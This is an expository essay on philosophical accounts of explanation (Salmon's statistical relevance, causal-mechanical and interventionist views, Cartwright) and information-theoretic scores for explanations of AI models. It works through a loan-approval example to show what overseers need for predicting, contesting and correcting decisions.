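# Is Statistical Relevance Enough for Explanations That Overseers Can Act On?

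## Accounts of explanation and the overseer's three tasks

An explanation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's decision is an account of why the system decided as it did. It may be a list of the inputs that most affected the decision, a passage of text, or a description of the computation inside the system. Overseers depend on such accounts. They are people, sometimes helped by another model, who are responsible for checking an AI system's decisions and can act on what they find. Loan officers, auditors and software engineers all sometimes fill this role. Many researchers score explanations by how much information they carry about the system's output. This approach revives an older idea from the philosophy of science, that explaining an outcome means listing the factors statistically relevant to it. A factor is statistically relevant if knowing it changes the outcome's probability.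 The American philosopher Wesley Salmon worked out this idea in detail around 1970. By 1984 he had concluded that it was insufficient, and he and others turned to accounts based on causes.

### A lender's model

A lender uses a model to decide on loan applications. The model reads only each applicant's income band, approving those in the high band and refusing those in the low band. The two bands are equally common. The model never reads postcodes, but income limits where people can afford to live, so 90% of high-band applicants live in the town's more expensive postcodes and 90% of low-band applicants live in its cheaper ones. Someone who sees only addresses and decisions will find that 90% of applicants from the more expensive postcodes get their loan, compared with 10% from the cheaper ones.

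Information theory puts a number on that connection. Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits. For an outcome Y whose possible values y have probabilities P(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y).

The lender approves half of all applications, so before anyone knows anything about an applicant the decision has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as the toss of a fair coin. Learning the postcode leaves a chance of 0.1 that the decision goes against the pattern. The entropy that remains is

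H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits.

Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X, where H(Y|X) is the average entropy of Y that remains after one learns X. Postcode therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the decision, while income band carries the full 1 bit.

By this measure, postcode accounts for more than half of the information about the decision, yet changing the postcode doesn't change the decision. An applicant who moves across town on the same income gets the same answer, and so does one whose address a clerk has mistyped. These facts are consistent because the 0.53 bits measure what an observer can infer from a postcode, and a symptom can be as informative as a cause.

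### Predicting, contesting, correcting

How much this matters depends on what the overseer is trying to do. Predicting means forecasting the model's decisions, including those on new or changed cases. The rule "more expensive postcode, approved" correctly predicts nine in ten decisions for applicants like those the lender has already seen, but it does badly on changed cases. If we change an approved applicant's postcode from a more expensive one to a cheaper one and leave everything else the same, the rule predicts a refusal, but the model still approves the applicant.

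Contesting means challenging one decision. A refused applicant, or an overseer acting on her complaint, wants to find a mistaken fact or an unacceptable ground, whether or not the law requires the lender to give reasons. A lender might refuse her because it put her in the wrong income band, but tell her that her postcode is correlated with refusal. She may then spend weeks disputing her address, which played no part in the decision, when a payslip would have settled the matter.

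Correcting means changing the model or its use so that an error stops. Suppose an auditor considers the gap in approvals between postcodes unfair and has the lender delete every postcode from its records. Approvals do not change, because the model never had the postcodes, and the gap becomes harder to see.

### Salmon's statistical-relevance model

Salmon was reacting to Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation dominated the subject from the late 1940s. Hempel held that an explanation is an argument from laws and particular facts which shows that the event was to be expected. In *Statistical Explanation* (1971), Salmon collected cases that met Hempel's conditions but explained nothing. In one, John Jones avoids pregnancy; he has regularly taken his wife's birth control pills, and every man who does so avoids pregnancy. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills are irrelevant.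 In another, a person recovers from a cold after taking vitamin C, as nearly everyone who takes it does, but the vitamin C is irrelevant because nearly all colds clear up within a week with or without it.

In Salmon's replacement, a request for explanation has the form "why is this x, which is an A, also a B?" An answer cites a further property C that makes a difference within the class A:

P(B|A.C) ≠ P(B|A),

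where A.C stands for the cases that are both A and C. Jones's pills fail the test. The probability of pregnancy among men who take them equals the probability among men in general, which is zero. Among women the two probabilities differ, so for Mrs Jones the pills are relevant.

Since several factors may matter together, Salmon required a homogeneous partition of the cases rather than a single relevant property. Such a partition divides the cases into groups with different outcome probabilities, and no further factor can split any group into subgroups with different probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, a full explanation states the probability of B in the whole class A, the partition with the probability of B in each group, and the group to which the case belongs.

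In Salmon's medical example, patients with a streptococcus infection either take penicillin or do not, and their strain of the bacterium either resists penicillin or does not. Penicillin does nothing against a resistant strain, so three of the four combinations share one rate of quick recovery, and only patients who took penicillin for a non-resistant strain do better. The homogeneous partition therefore has two groups. Suppose that half of all patients took penicillin for a non-resistant strain, and that 90% of them recover quickly, compared with 20% of everyone else. The overall rate is then 55%. If a patient in the first group recovered quickly, the explanation consists of the overall rate, the two groups with their respective rates, and the fact that she belongs to the first. If the partition ignored resistance, the group of treated patients would mix people with different recovery rates.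 Adding eye colour would split the groups further even though it makes no difference to recovery.

An explanation of this kind is no longer an argument, and it need not make the outcome likely. If a second patient in the same group fails to recover quickly, the same three pieces of information explain that as well. Salmon accepted this consequence. He argued that improbable things do happen, and that in a truly homogeneous group no further factor separates the patients who recover quickly from those who don't.

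Salmon also proposed a score, the degree of inhomogeneity, which is four times the variance of the outcome probabilities across the homogeneous partition and runs from 0 to 1. In the lender's case, the overall approval rate is 0.5 and the two income bands have rates of 1 and 0, so the variance is 0.25 and the degree is 1. Sorting the applicants by income removes all of this inhomogeneity. Sorting them by postcode instead leaves a degree of 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 inside each group, so it removes only 0.64. Salmon remarked that moving to a homogeneous partition increases one's information about each case, and the information scores that researchers now apply to explanations of AI models measure a closely related gain.

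Real homogeneity is hard to achieve. Recovery from strep surely also depends on the patient's immune system and general health, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that any explanation in medicine or social science meets Salmon's condition. The condition seems easier to meet for a deterministic computer model, because the full input settles the output. The definition then gives two groups, the inputs that the model approves and those it refuses, and the remaining problem is how to describe them. Salmon did not allow a description that one could apply only after seeing the result. For the lender's model, "high income" and "low income" are enough. For a model with thousands of inputs, an exact description could be about as long as the model itself.

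### Screening off, and what it leaves open

The obvious objection to the statistical-relevance model concerns the barometer. When the reading drops sharply, a storm becomes much more probable, so the drop is statistically relevant to the storm. It does not explain the storm. Salmon's answer was a relation he took from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. One factor screens off another if, for anyone who knows the first, the second no longer changes the outcome's probability. In symbols, D screens off C from B within the class A when

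P(B|A.C.D) = P(B|A.D) ≠ P(B|A.C).

A widespread fall in atmospheric pressure screens off the barometer reading from the storm. When the pressure has fallen, storms are equally frequent whether or not a barometer has registered the fall. The reading does not screen off the fall in pressure, because the barometer may be broken or somebody may have tampered with it. Salmon's rule was that an explanation must replace a screened-off factor with the factor that screens it off. He allowed that the barometer has some explanatory value for a person who does not yet know that it is only a symptom.

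Salmon's model handles the lender's case correctly. The approval rate for high-income applicants is 100% in both more expensive and cheaper postcodes, while the rate for all residents of more expensive postcodes is 90%. Income screens off postcode, so for an overseer who already knows the income band, the postcode's 0.53 bits fall to zero. A careful user of Salmon's model would have left postcode out of the explanation, which is better than reporting the 0.53 bits alone. But the overseer needs sufficiently detailed income records. If the lender's model used exact salaries and the overseer had only broad bands, postcode could still carry information within each band and would look like a separate factor.

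In 1971 Salmon thought that screening off handled the barometer case without any separate notion of cause. But different causal arrangements can produce the same screening off. In the barometer case, pressure is a common cause of the barometer reading and the storm. If instead the barometer reading drove the pressure and the pressure drove the storm, pressure would still screen off the barometer reading from the storm, and every other relevance relation among the three variables would also be unchanged.

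If income (I) is a common cause of postcode (Z) and the decision (D), the probability of any combination of the three is P(I) P(Z|I) P(D|I). If postcode instead influences income, for example because people in more expensive areas can reach better-paid jobs, and the decision depends only on income, the probability is P(Z) P(I|Z) P(D|I). But P(I) P(Z|I) and P(Z) P(I|Z) both equal the probability of a given income together with a given postcode. The two causal arrangements can therefore produce the same frequencies in every table an overseer could draw up, even though they imply different effects when people move.

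| | Income shapes postcode (common cause) | Postcode shapes income (chain) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate among residents of dearer postcodes | 90% | 90% |
| Information that postcode carries about the decision | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| The same, for someone who knows the income band | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Approval rate among people picked at random and moved to a dearer postcode | 50% | 90% |

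The columns differ only in the last row, and we could not work out that row from any amount of data of the kind in the first three. Knowledge from outside the table sometimes helps. For instance, the applicant earns her income before the decision, so we can rule out any arrangement in which the decision causes the income.

The comparison assumes the causal Markov condition, which helps Salmon. Under this condition, a variable is independent of everything except its effects, given its direct causes. With more variables, the number of causal arrangements that fit the same relevance relations may grow much larger, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Philosophers still disagree about how far probabilities can ground causal claims. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, contends that theories that try to build causation out of probabilities cannot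 explain why scientists' methods for inferring causes from data succeed.

### Tracing the process

In his 1984 book, *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, Salmon kept statistical relevance as the first of two stages. As Woodward describes it in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation* (1989), one first assembles the relevance relations, much as before, and then gives a causal account of why they hold. Only the causal claims now explain, and the relevance relations serve as evidence for them.

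For the second stage, Salmon needed an account of causes, and he wanted a physical one. On his causal-mechanical account, an explanation traces the causal processes and interactions that led to an event and, where the event's own nature is in question, those that make it up. A causal process is one that can transmit a mark. If a baseball is scuffed with sandpaper, the scuff stays on the ball as it flies. A shadow is a pseudo-process because it can't transmit a mark; if a bump distorts it, it recovers its shape as soon as it has passed. A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and both are changed afterward, as when two cars collide and dent their fenders. Two beams of light that cross and continue as before have not interacted.

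Tracing can help an overseer rule out factors that are correlated with an outcome but don't cause it. Salmon (1997), in *Causality and Explanation*, describes a businesswoman who usually reaches her office at nine and makes herself instant coffee. On the days she takes the seven o'clock bus instead, she finds fresh coffee brewed and a colleague from another site waiting. The early bus is correlated with both the coffee and the colleague, as a common cause would be, but no process connects the bus to the coffee pot. The real common cause is an appointment that her secretary made by telephone the day before. Similarly, an overseer could immediately rule out postcode as a cause by checking a log of what the lender's model reads, since no postcode enters the computation.

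The account runs into difficulty when the irrelevant factor does travel along the process. Hitchcock (1995) illustrated this with a game of pool in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*. A player chalks her cue and strikes the cue ball, which hits the eight ball and sends it into the corner pocket. The stroke gives the cue ball momentum and also leaves a spot of blue chalk on it. The ball would have neither without the stroke, and it carries both across the table, so both are marks in Salmon's sense. Only the momentum is relevant to the eight ball's going into the pocket, but a complete map of the processes and interactions does not show which mark is relevant. Hitchcock argued that relevance holds between properties, whereas the map shows only that some process ran from one point to another and carried something.

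Salmon had by then replaced marks with conserved quantities such as momentum and electric charge, partly to avoid relying on claims about what would have happened otherwise. Hitchcock replied that the cue ball carries linear momentum, angular momentum and charge, but only its linear momentum explains the shot. Salmon conceded the point and now held that neither relevance relations nor connecting processes explain anything without the other.

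The combination may not be enough. Suppose that careful players chalk their cues more often and also aim better. Chalk on the cue ball will then be correlated with sunk shots, and the ball does carry the chalk to the point of impact, so the blue spot passes both tests until someone compares shots of equal momentum and direction. The same problem would arise if the lender bought a new model that copied postcode through every step of the calculation without it affecting the result. A trace would show both income and postcode at every step from the form to the decision, and postcode would still have its 0.53 bits, so it would pass both tests too.

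The problem is worse for systems with many parts. Woodward asked what tracing could amount to for a gas, where nobody can follow each molecule and its collisions. Physicists explain the gas's behaviour by leaving out nearly all of that detail and working with averages, which lets them see which features of the gas matter to its pressure and which do not. Explanations of how a large neural network works internally face much the same problem. Since about 1990, philosophers known as the new mechanists have carried Salmon's project into biology, where an explanation describes organised parts, such as the ion channels in a nerve cell's membrane, and what each contributes. They disagree about how much detail a good explanation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* records that Carl Craver, a leading new mechanist, borrowed from a rival theory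 to address which parts are relevant.

### Intervening

The rival is the interventionist account, the view that to explain is to show how the outcome would change under interventions on its causes. Its main author is James Woodward. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, opens with a textbook case, the electric field around a long straight wire with charge spread evenly along it:

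E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant of nature. One can deduce the field's strength from this formula, and Hempel would have stopped there. Woodward's interest was in the other questions that the same formula answers. Double the charge and the field doubles. Move twice as far away and it halves. Swap the copper wire for an iron one with the same charge and nothing happens. Woodward called these "what if things had been different" questions, and he held that an explanation explains by answering a range of them. Relevance comes along with the answers, since a factor belongs in the explanation if changing it would change the outcome.

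In one ordinary sense, there would have been no storm if the barometer had not dropped, because a steady barometer would have meant steady pressure. Woodward excluded this interpretation by restricting how the change can be made. To test whether X causes Y, the intervention must be the sole cause of the change in X and must not be correlated with Y's other causes, and it can affect Y only through X. Moving the dial by hand meets these conditions and does not produce a storm.

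The lender's town shows why the conditions on an intervention matter. A woman gets a promotion, moves to a more expensive postcode, applies again and gets her loan. Her move was not an intervention on postcode, because the promotion that prompted it also raised her income. A lottery that assigned homes without changing anyone's income would have been one. The overseer must also specify which variable she is setting. If postcode did affect income, as in the table's second column, changing the address on the form would still have no effect, while moving house might eventually have a large one.

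Woodward's definition mentions causes, so it cannot reduce causation to something simpler. This does not make the definition too circular to use, because one can know how a change in X came about without yet knowing whether X affects Y. Epidemiologists often have to work hard to arrange such a change, but an overseer with access to a model can often do it in seconds by submitting the same application twice with one entry altered. The interventionist account therefore suits AI systems better than it suits most of the sciences for which Woodward devised it.

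Woodward also required the generalisation in an explanation to be invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the factors it mentions. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true and may stay true whatever the weather, but it becomes false if someone puts a penny in the pocket. The rule that links more expensive postcodes to approval is similar, since it fits 90% of past cases but fails as soon as someone changes only the postcode. The rule on income holds under any change of income band on the form. Invariance comes in degrees. Hooke's law, that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, holds until someone stretches the spring too far, and the rule on income holds until the lender retrains its model.

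Critics have objected that the account favours ever more detail. A description of every molecule lets us answer more what-if questions than a description of the gas, so it would seem to be the better explanation. By the same reasoning, a printout of a model's parameters would beat the sentence "it goes by income band". Woodward has replied, and philosophers still debate the objection. It has less force for an overseer, who has particular questions. Someone handling a complaint needs to know what would have changed this decision, and extra answers about millions of parameters do not help her.

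### Associations and effective strategies

Nancy Cartwright (1979) had reached a similar conclusion almost two decades earlier by thinking about action. *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* begins with a letter from TIAA, an insurer of college teachers, which told her that its policyholders live longer on average than people insured by commercial companies, but that buying a policy would not lengthen her life. Giving up smoking is an effective way to live longer, but buying the insurance is not, even though the association is real. Her other example comes from the French canal builders in Central America, who found that spraying oil on swamps checked malaria and that burying contaminated blankets did not. Which strategies work is an objective fact. Since associations alone do not distinguish effective strategies from ineffective ones, Cartwright concluded that the difference must lie in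 causal laws.

Cartwright uses Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population reverses in each of its parts, to challenge the idea that a sufficiently full set of associations would reveal the causal laws. Her example is smoking, heart disease and exercise, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose the risk of heart disease is 10% for smokers who exercise and 5% for non-smokers who exercise, and 40% and 30% for smokers and non-smokers who do not. Smoking raises the risk in both groups. But if 90% of smokers exercise and only 10% of non-smokers do, 13% of all smokers get heart disease, against 27.5% of all non-smokers, so someone relying on the overall association would wrongly recommend smoking.

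The remedy is to hold other causes fixed. On Cartwright's principle, C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every group of cases that are alike in all other causes of E. Applying the principle requires already knowing those other causes, so it links causal laws to associations without reducing causal laws to associations. Cartwright held that two worlds could have all the same laws of association and still differ in their causal laws, and the lender's table is a small example of this.

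She also disagreed with Salmon about what a set of facts can explain. She imagines spraying the poison oak in her garden with a defoliant that kills 90% of the plants it touches. On Salmon's model, the spraying is statistically relevant to both survival and death, so it helps explain why some plants survived as well as why others died. Cartwright thought it explains only the deaths, since the spray lowers a plant's chance of surviving. An applicant who asks why the lender refused her would probably agree with Cartwright, because she wants to know what counted against her. A factor that made approval more likely doesn't answer her question, even if it is statistically relevant.

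Contesting a decision and correcting a model are both strategies in Cartwright's sense, because the overseer acts to bring about a different result. A letter advising the refused applicant to move to a more expensive postcode would resemble the insurer's letter without the disclaimer. The association is still useful as evidence, the role Salmon gave it in 1984. A gap of 80 percentage points between postcodes is a good reason to open an inquiry, which would lead to the rule on income, the only thing the lender could change that would alter who gets a loan. For forecasting, the association is enough. A branch manager can use addresses to estimate roughly how many of next month's applicants will get loans, provided that the relationship between incomes and addresses in the town stays the same.

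## Measuring how much an explanation reveals

The simplest kind of information score is a count of bits, such as the 0.53 bits that postcode carries about the lender's decisions. Researchers now use more elaborate scores to grade explanations of AI models. Anyone designing such a score must choose what the information is about, which cases to average over and who the reader is. Different choices can reverse the ranking of the same explanations.

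### Greeno's transmitted information

The American psychologist James Greeno proposed one of the first such scores around 1970, while Salmon was working out his own model. Greeno wanted to grade whole theories. In *Evaluation of statistical hypotheses using information transmitted* (1970), he argued that this is less problematic than grading explanations of single occurrences, and a better guide to the state of knowledge. A theory in his sense gives probabilities for two sets of variables: M, whose values need explaining, and S, whose values do the explaining. In one of his examples, from *Theoretical Entities in Statistical Explanation* (1970), M consists of medical symptoms such as fever and coughing. The information that the theory transmits is

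I = H(S) + H(M) − H(S × M),

where H(S × M) is the entropy of the two sets together. Since H(S × M) equals H(S) + H(M|S), the formula reduces to H(M) − H(M|S), the mutual information between S and M.

This is also the information carried by the cell of Salmon's partition into which a case falls. H(M|S) is an average. For each combination of explanatory facts, one takes the entropy of the outcome among the cases with that combination, then weights it by how common the combination is. Two combinations share a cell when the outcome has the same probabilities in both. Their entropies are therefore equal, and merging them leaves the average where it was. If C is the cell,

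H(M|S) = Σ P(s) H(M|s) = Σ P(c) H(M|c) = H(M|C),

with the first sum over combinations s and the second over cells c. Subtracting from H(M) gives the same score both ways. Shalizi, in *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances*, remarks that neither Salmon nor Greeno pointed this out. Statisticians call such a cell a sufficient statistic, because it keeps everything in S that bears on M.

In the strep example, each cell holds half of the patients and the recovery rates are 90% and 20%, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.993 bits. Knowing a patient's cell leaves an average of 0.595 bits of uncertainty, so the partition transmits about 0.40 bits. A full table of the four combinations of treatment and strain transmits exactly as much. A theory that recorded only who took penicillin, and not whether the strain was resistant, would transmit less: about 0.25 bits if 10% of patients took the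 drug for a resistant strain.

Greeno also proved a simple form of Fano's inequality, which links the remaining entropy to the errors a forecaster cannot avoid. For a yes-or-no outcome, the error rate e must satisfy H(e) ≥ H(M|S). Postcode leaves H(0.1) bits of uncertainty about the lender's decision, so anyone forecasting from postcodes alone will get at least 10% of decisions wrong. An overseer whose task is forecasting can therefore use a score of this kind to calculate a limit on how accurate their forecasts can be.

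Greeno's score is a less direct measure of how good an explanation is. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose paper appeared in the same volume as Salmon's, held that one can fully explain why ten coin tosses came out in a particular order by describing the process as independent tosses of a fair coin. Shalizi observes that Greeno's score for this explanation would be 0, even though no stronger explanation exists. A low score can mean that the explanation is poor, or that there is little to explain. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon judged Greeno's approach the most promising for philosophers who tie explanation to what a person has reason to expect. He also noted that it applies only to laws and theories. Greeno offered no way to grade an explanation of a particular fact, which is what someone handling a complaint needs.

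### Rare conditions

Suppose a second lender's model denies about 30% of applications. Flag F, an alert on the applicant's file, occurs in 0.1% of cases and always causes denial. Without the flag, the denial rate is 30%. Feature G, say a short credit history, is present in half of cases and raises the denial rate from 20% to 40%.

For the flag, the overall denial rate is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.3 = 0.3007, and no uncertainty remains about flagged cases. The transmitted information is

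H(0.3007) − 0.999 × H(0.3) = 0.8821 − 0.8804 = 0.0017 bits.

For G, the overall rate is 30% and the score is

H(0.3) − ½H(0.2) − ½H(0.4) = 0.8813 − 0.3610 − 0.4855 = 0.035 bits.

G scores about twenty times as much as F, although F settles every case in which it occurs and G settles none.

In *On an Information-Theoretic Model of Explanation* (1987), Woodward objected to this feature of Greeno's measure, arguing that no plausible measure of explanatory power should depend on how probable the initial conditions are. Suppose a faulty update puts flag F on half of all files. The flag's score rises to 0.49 bits, nearly 300 times the old figure, yet the model treats flagged files as it did before, and a flagged applicant has the same explanation for her denial as she would have had before the update. Woodward also objected to how the score depends on the size of the conditional probabilities.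 If a feature present in half of cases raises the denial rate by 20 percentage points, it scores 0.029 bits when the rise is from 40% to 60%, 0.035 bits from 20% to 40%, and 0.108 bits from 0% to 20%. It is hard to see why the last should explain nearly four times as much as the first.

Still, the average measures something overseers care about. In 100,000 applications, flag F appears 100 times. About 30 of those applicants would have been denied anyway, so F adds about 70 denials, whereas G adds 10,000. A manager forecasting next month's denials can ignore F but not G. Woodward's objection seems right about explaining a denial but wrong about forecasting.

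Hanna (1978), in *On Transmitted Information as a Measure of Explanatory Power*, had already proposed a rival to Greeno's measure. Greeno located the explanation in the conditional probabilities linking S to M, whereas Hanna took a theory to be a hypothetical structure from which those probabilities follow. Its explanatory power is the information about M that it absorbs from S. When someone estimates the theory's parameters from observed values of M, the theory also absorbs information from M, which Hanna counted as descriptive power only. For example, one auditor might read in the model's code that a flag forces a denial, and another might estimate a 100% denial rate from last month's decisions. Both would have the same conditional probabilities and so the same score on Greeno's measure, which cannot separate explanatory from descriptive power. The distinction matters whenever an overseer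 fits a rule to past decisions and then reports how well it accounts for them. It does not answer Woodward's objection, however, because Hanna proved that Greeno's measure is a limiting case of his own, and in that case at least the rare flag would still score 0.0017 bits.

A better reply is to score the single case. For an applicant whom the model denied and whose file carries the flag, the score is the reduction in surprise at her denial:

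log₂ [P(denied|F) / P(denied)] = log₂ (1 / 0.3007) = 1.73 bits.

For a denied applicant with feature G, the score is log₂ (0.4 / 0.3), or about 0.42 bits. F now scores four times as high as G, which reverses their order under Greeno's measure. The two kinds of score are compatible because Greeno's measure is the average of the single-case scores over all cases. Almost all of F's 0.0017 bits comes from multiplying 1.73 bits by the 0.1% of cases in which the flag occurs.

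| Score, in bits | Flag F | Feature G |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the lender's cases | 0.0017 | 0.035 |
| Average if half of all cases had the flag or feature | 0.49 | 0.035 |
| One denied case, compared with the overall denial rate | 1.73 | 0.42 |
| One denied case, compared with the denial rate without the flag or feature | 1.74 | 1.00 |

The third row still depends a little on how common the flag is. If half of all files carried it, the overall denial rate would be 65%, so a flagged applicant's denial would be less surprising and the flag would score only 0.62 bits. The last row removes this dependence by comparing flagged cases with unflagged ones. An applicant would want this comparison too, because she wants to know what would have happened without the flag.

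In *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, Schupbach and Sprenger (2011) derive from general conditions a single-case measure of how much less surprising a hypothesis h makes a fact e. They prove that every measure meeting their first four conditions rises with the ratio P(h|e) / P(h|not e). For G the ratio is 0.667 / 0.429, or about 1.6. The flag never appears on an approved application, so its ratio has a denominator of zero and it has maximum explanatory power, as does any hypothesis that guarantees the fact. One of their conditions resembles Woodward's demand that the prior probability of h should not matter, but they impose it only when e would be certain if h were false.

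Schupbach and Sprenger apply their measure only to hypotheses that already explain the fact. That restriction matters because a feature can score highly without explaining the decision. At the first lender, an approved applicant's more expensive postcode scores log₂ (0.9 / 0.5) = 0.85 bits, twice what G scores for a denial, even though the model never read the postcode. Kinney (2023), in *Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and Explanatory Power*, makes the causal requirement explicit. He proves that only one family of measures satisfies two premises: a causal explanation is more powerful the more of the causal history it cites, and it is more powerful the better the cause allows one to predict the effect. Someone must still find out what the causal history is before applying such a measure. Interventional information makes causation part of the score itself, since it measures the average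 reduction in uncertainty about an outcome when a variable is set by intervention.

### Information about what

Most scores for explanations of AI models keep Greeno's quantity and change what stands in for S and M. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, put selected input features in place of S and the model's output in place of M. Their explainer E is a network that selects k features for each input, and they train it to solve

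max I(X_S; Y), where S is the set of features that E selects for input X.

X_S stands for the values of those features and Y for the model's output. The best selection for an input x minimises the expected value of log 1/P(Y|x_S), the length of the message needed to tell someone the output if she has seen only the selected features. Calculating P(Y|x_S) is impractical for a large model, so Chen and colleagues trained a second network to approximate it. An approximate distribution can never have a higher expected log-probability than the true one, so it gives a lower bound on the information the selected features carry about the output. They trained this network and the explainer together to raise that bound. Once trained, the explainer needs a single pass per input, whereas some older attribution methods run the model thousands of times.

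Scoring features together can reveal information that scoring them separately misses. Suppose the first lender's form records income band in two codes, each equally likely to be A or B, and the band is high when the codes match. Either code alone carries 0 bits about the decision, but both together carry the full bit. Chen and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the output depended on the product of two features that were each uninformative alone.

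An explainer network that chooses which features to show sees the whole input, so its choice can reveal the output even when the features' values don't. For example, it could highlight the applicant's surname whenever the model approves and her telephone number whenever it refuses. Neither entry affects the decision, but a reader who learns the pattern gets the full bit of information about the outcome. *Hide&Seek* (2026) formally treats this problem, which is called information leakage. Methods of this type usually replace the unselected features with filler to keep the second network's input the same size, and the position of the filler can reveal which features the explainer kept.

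Correlated features create a different difficulty. *MCIR* (2026) scores a feature by the information it adds beyond a chosen neighbourhood of features that depend on it, divided by the information in the feature and its neighbourhood together:

I(Q; X_i | neighbours) / I(Q; X_i and neighbours),

where Q is the output. For the first lender, with postcode and income as neighbours, postcode scores 0 / 1 = 0, which is Salmon's screening off turned into a score. Income scores 0.47 / 1 = 0.47, because postcode already supplied the other 0.53 bits. An overseer might take that to mean that income settles about half of the matter, when it settles all of it. And if the neighbourhood happened to leave out income, postcode would score 1.

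Language models take thousands of words as input, and their explanations often take the form of highlighted text. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) estimates how much information the five strongest highlights in a passage carry about the model's behaviour, such as which of two passages it relied on. Dividing this estimate by H(Y) gives the fraction of uncertainty that the highlights remove. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same score. Both papers use five highlights because people tend to attend to a few causes rather than all of them, and both report consistent findings with three and nine. On this scale, flag F would score 0.2% and G 4%, so dividing by H(Y) does not help with rare conditions.

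It is easy to lose track of whether the information in a prose explanation is about the input or the answer. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2023) proposed a score for each. Relevance, I(X;E), is the information an explanation E shares with the input X, and informativeness, I(Y;E), is the information it carries about the answer Y. Zhu and Rudzicz estimated relevance by training a scorer to match each input to its own explanation within a batch of N, so the estimate cannot exceed log N. They applied both scores to a standard collection of sentence pairs, labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. Relevance mostly tracked the overlap in words and meaning between input and explanation. There was a slight trade-off between relevance and informativeness in free-prose explanations, but not in highlighted excerpts.

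ChatGPT wrote the prose explanations from a prompt that already contained the correct label, so a high I(Y;E) shows that the text fits the label but can't show why any model would have chosen it. An overseer needs information about what the model did, including when it was wrong. The word "informativeness" also needs careful reading. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a paper on misinformation detection, it means a rating from 1 to 5 that a large language model gives according to whether the text adds knowledge beyond the claim being checked. Researchers also use mutual information to compare reasoning traces with the answers that follow them, and there too it matters whether the answer is the model's own.

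### Information for whom

An explanation that repeats what a person already knows tells her nothing new. Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, build this into the score by conditioning on the user's background. Their measure is

I(e; ŷ | u),

where e is the explanation, ŷ the model's prediction and u a summary of the case as the user understands it. The best explanation is the one with the highest score among those simple enough to give. A branch manager who knows only an applicant's postcode gets 0.47 bits from learning her income band, and one who already has the payslip gets nothing.

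Jung and Nardelli work out the case in which the prediction and the user's summary are both weighted sums of normally distributed features. The best explanation of a given length then consists of the features that leave the least unexplained variance after accounting for the user's summary. Suppose a model predicts 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ from three independent features of equal variance, and an explanation may name only one. For a user with no background, it should name x₁, which cuts the variance from 14 to 5 and gives ½ log₂ (14/5) = 0.74 bits. A user who already judges cases by x₁ would learn nothing from that, so her explanation should name x₂, which cuts the remaining variance from 5 to 1 and gives 1.16 bits. A follow-up, *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), instead trains the model itself so that its predictions leave little uncertainty for a given user. For example, a hate-speech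 detector might learn to make predictions close to what a moderator would expect from certain keywords.

New information is not always what the listener needs. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) derives the preference for unknown causes from the more general assumption that speakers try to be useful. In one example, Alice is explaining a fire to Bob, who would rather not move house but would if droughts cause fires. The cause she should cite depends on the decision he faces. The account also allows for good explanations that cite an event the listener already knows to be a cause, which conditional mutual information can undervalue.

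Conditioning on what the reader knows leads to a puzzle when she knows a great deal. Feature attributions and similar explanations are computed from the model's input X and its output Ŷ. Write the explanation as Z = g(X, Ŷ). For anything T that the reader wants to learn about,

H(T | X, Ŷ, Z) = H(T | X, Ŷ), and therefore I(T; Z | X, Ŷ) = 0.

A reader who has the input and output can work out Z, so receiving it gives her no new information. If she has the model's full input, the output is redundant too. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an ideal reasoner who already has the input and output makes no better decisions on average with the explanation than without it. This result covers attributions, similar or contrasting cases, and summaries of the model's internal activity, as long as the input and output determine them.

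Part of the answer is that the ideal reasoner in the proof already knows how inputs, outputs and explanations go together, and overseers often don't. Suppose an overseer thinks the first lender's model is equally likely to read income or postcode. She sees that the model approved a high-income applicant from a more expensive postcode, which fits both possibilities. A truthful explanation that cites income gives her 1 bit of information about the model, even though she already had the input and output, because she couldn't predict the explanation from them. But people also find explanations useful when they have the model's code, even though, by the usual definition of information, an ideal reader of that code would learn nothing more from an explanation.

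### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop the ideal reader. Their standard example is an encrypted message. It has just as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but to everyone else it is worthless. Xu and colleagues represent the reader by a set V of prediction rules that she is able to use. Her remaining uncertainty is what the best of those rules leaves:

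H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y),

where f[x](y) is the probability that rule f gives to outcome y after seeing x. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since no single rule may reach it.) Usable information is the reduction that X brings about,

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X),

with ∅ meaning that she sees no input. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

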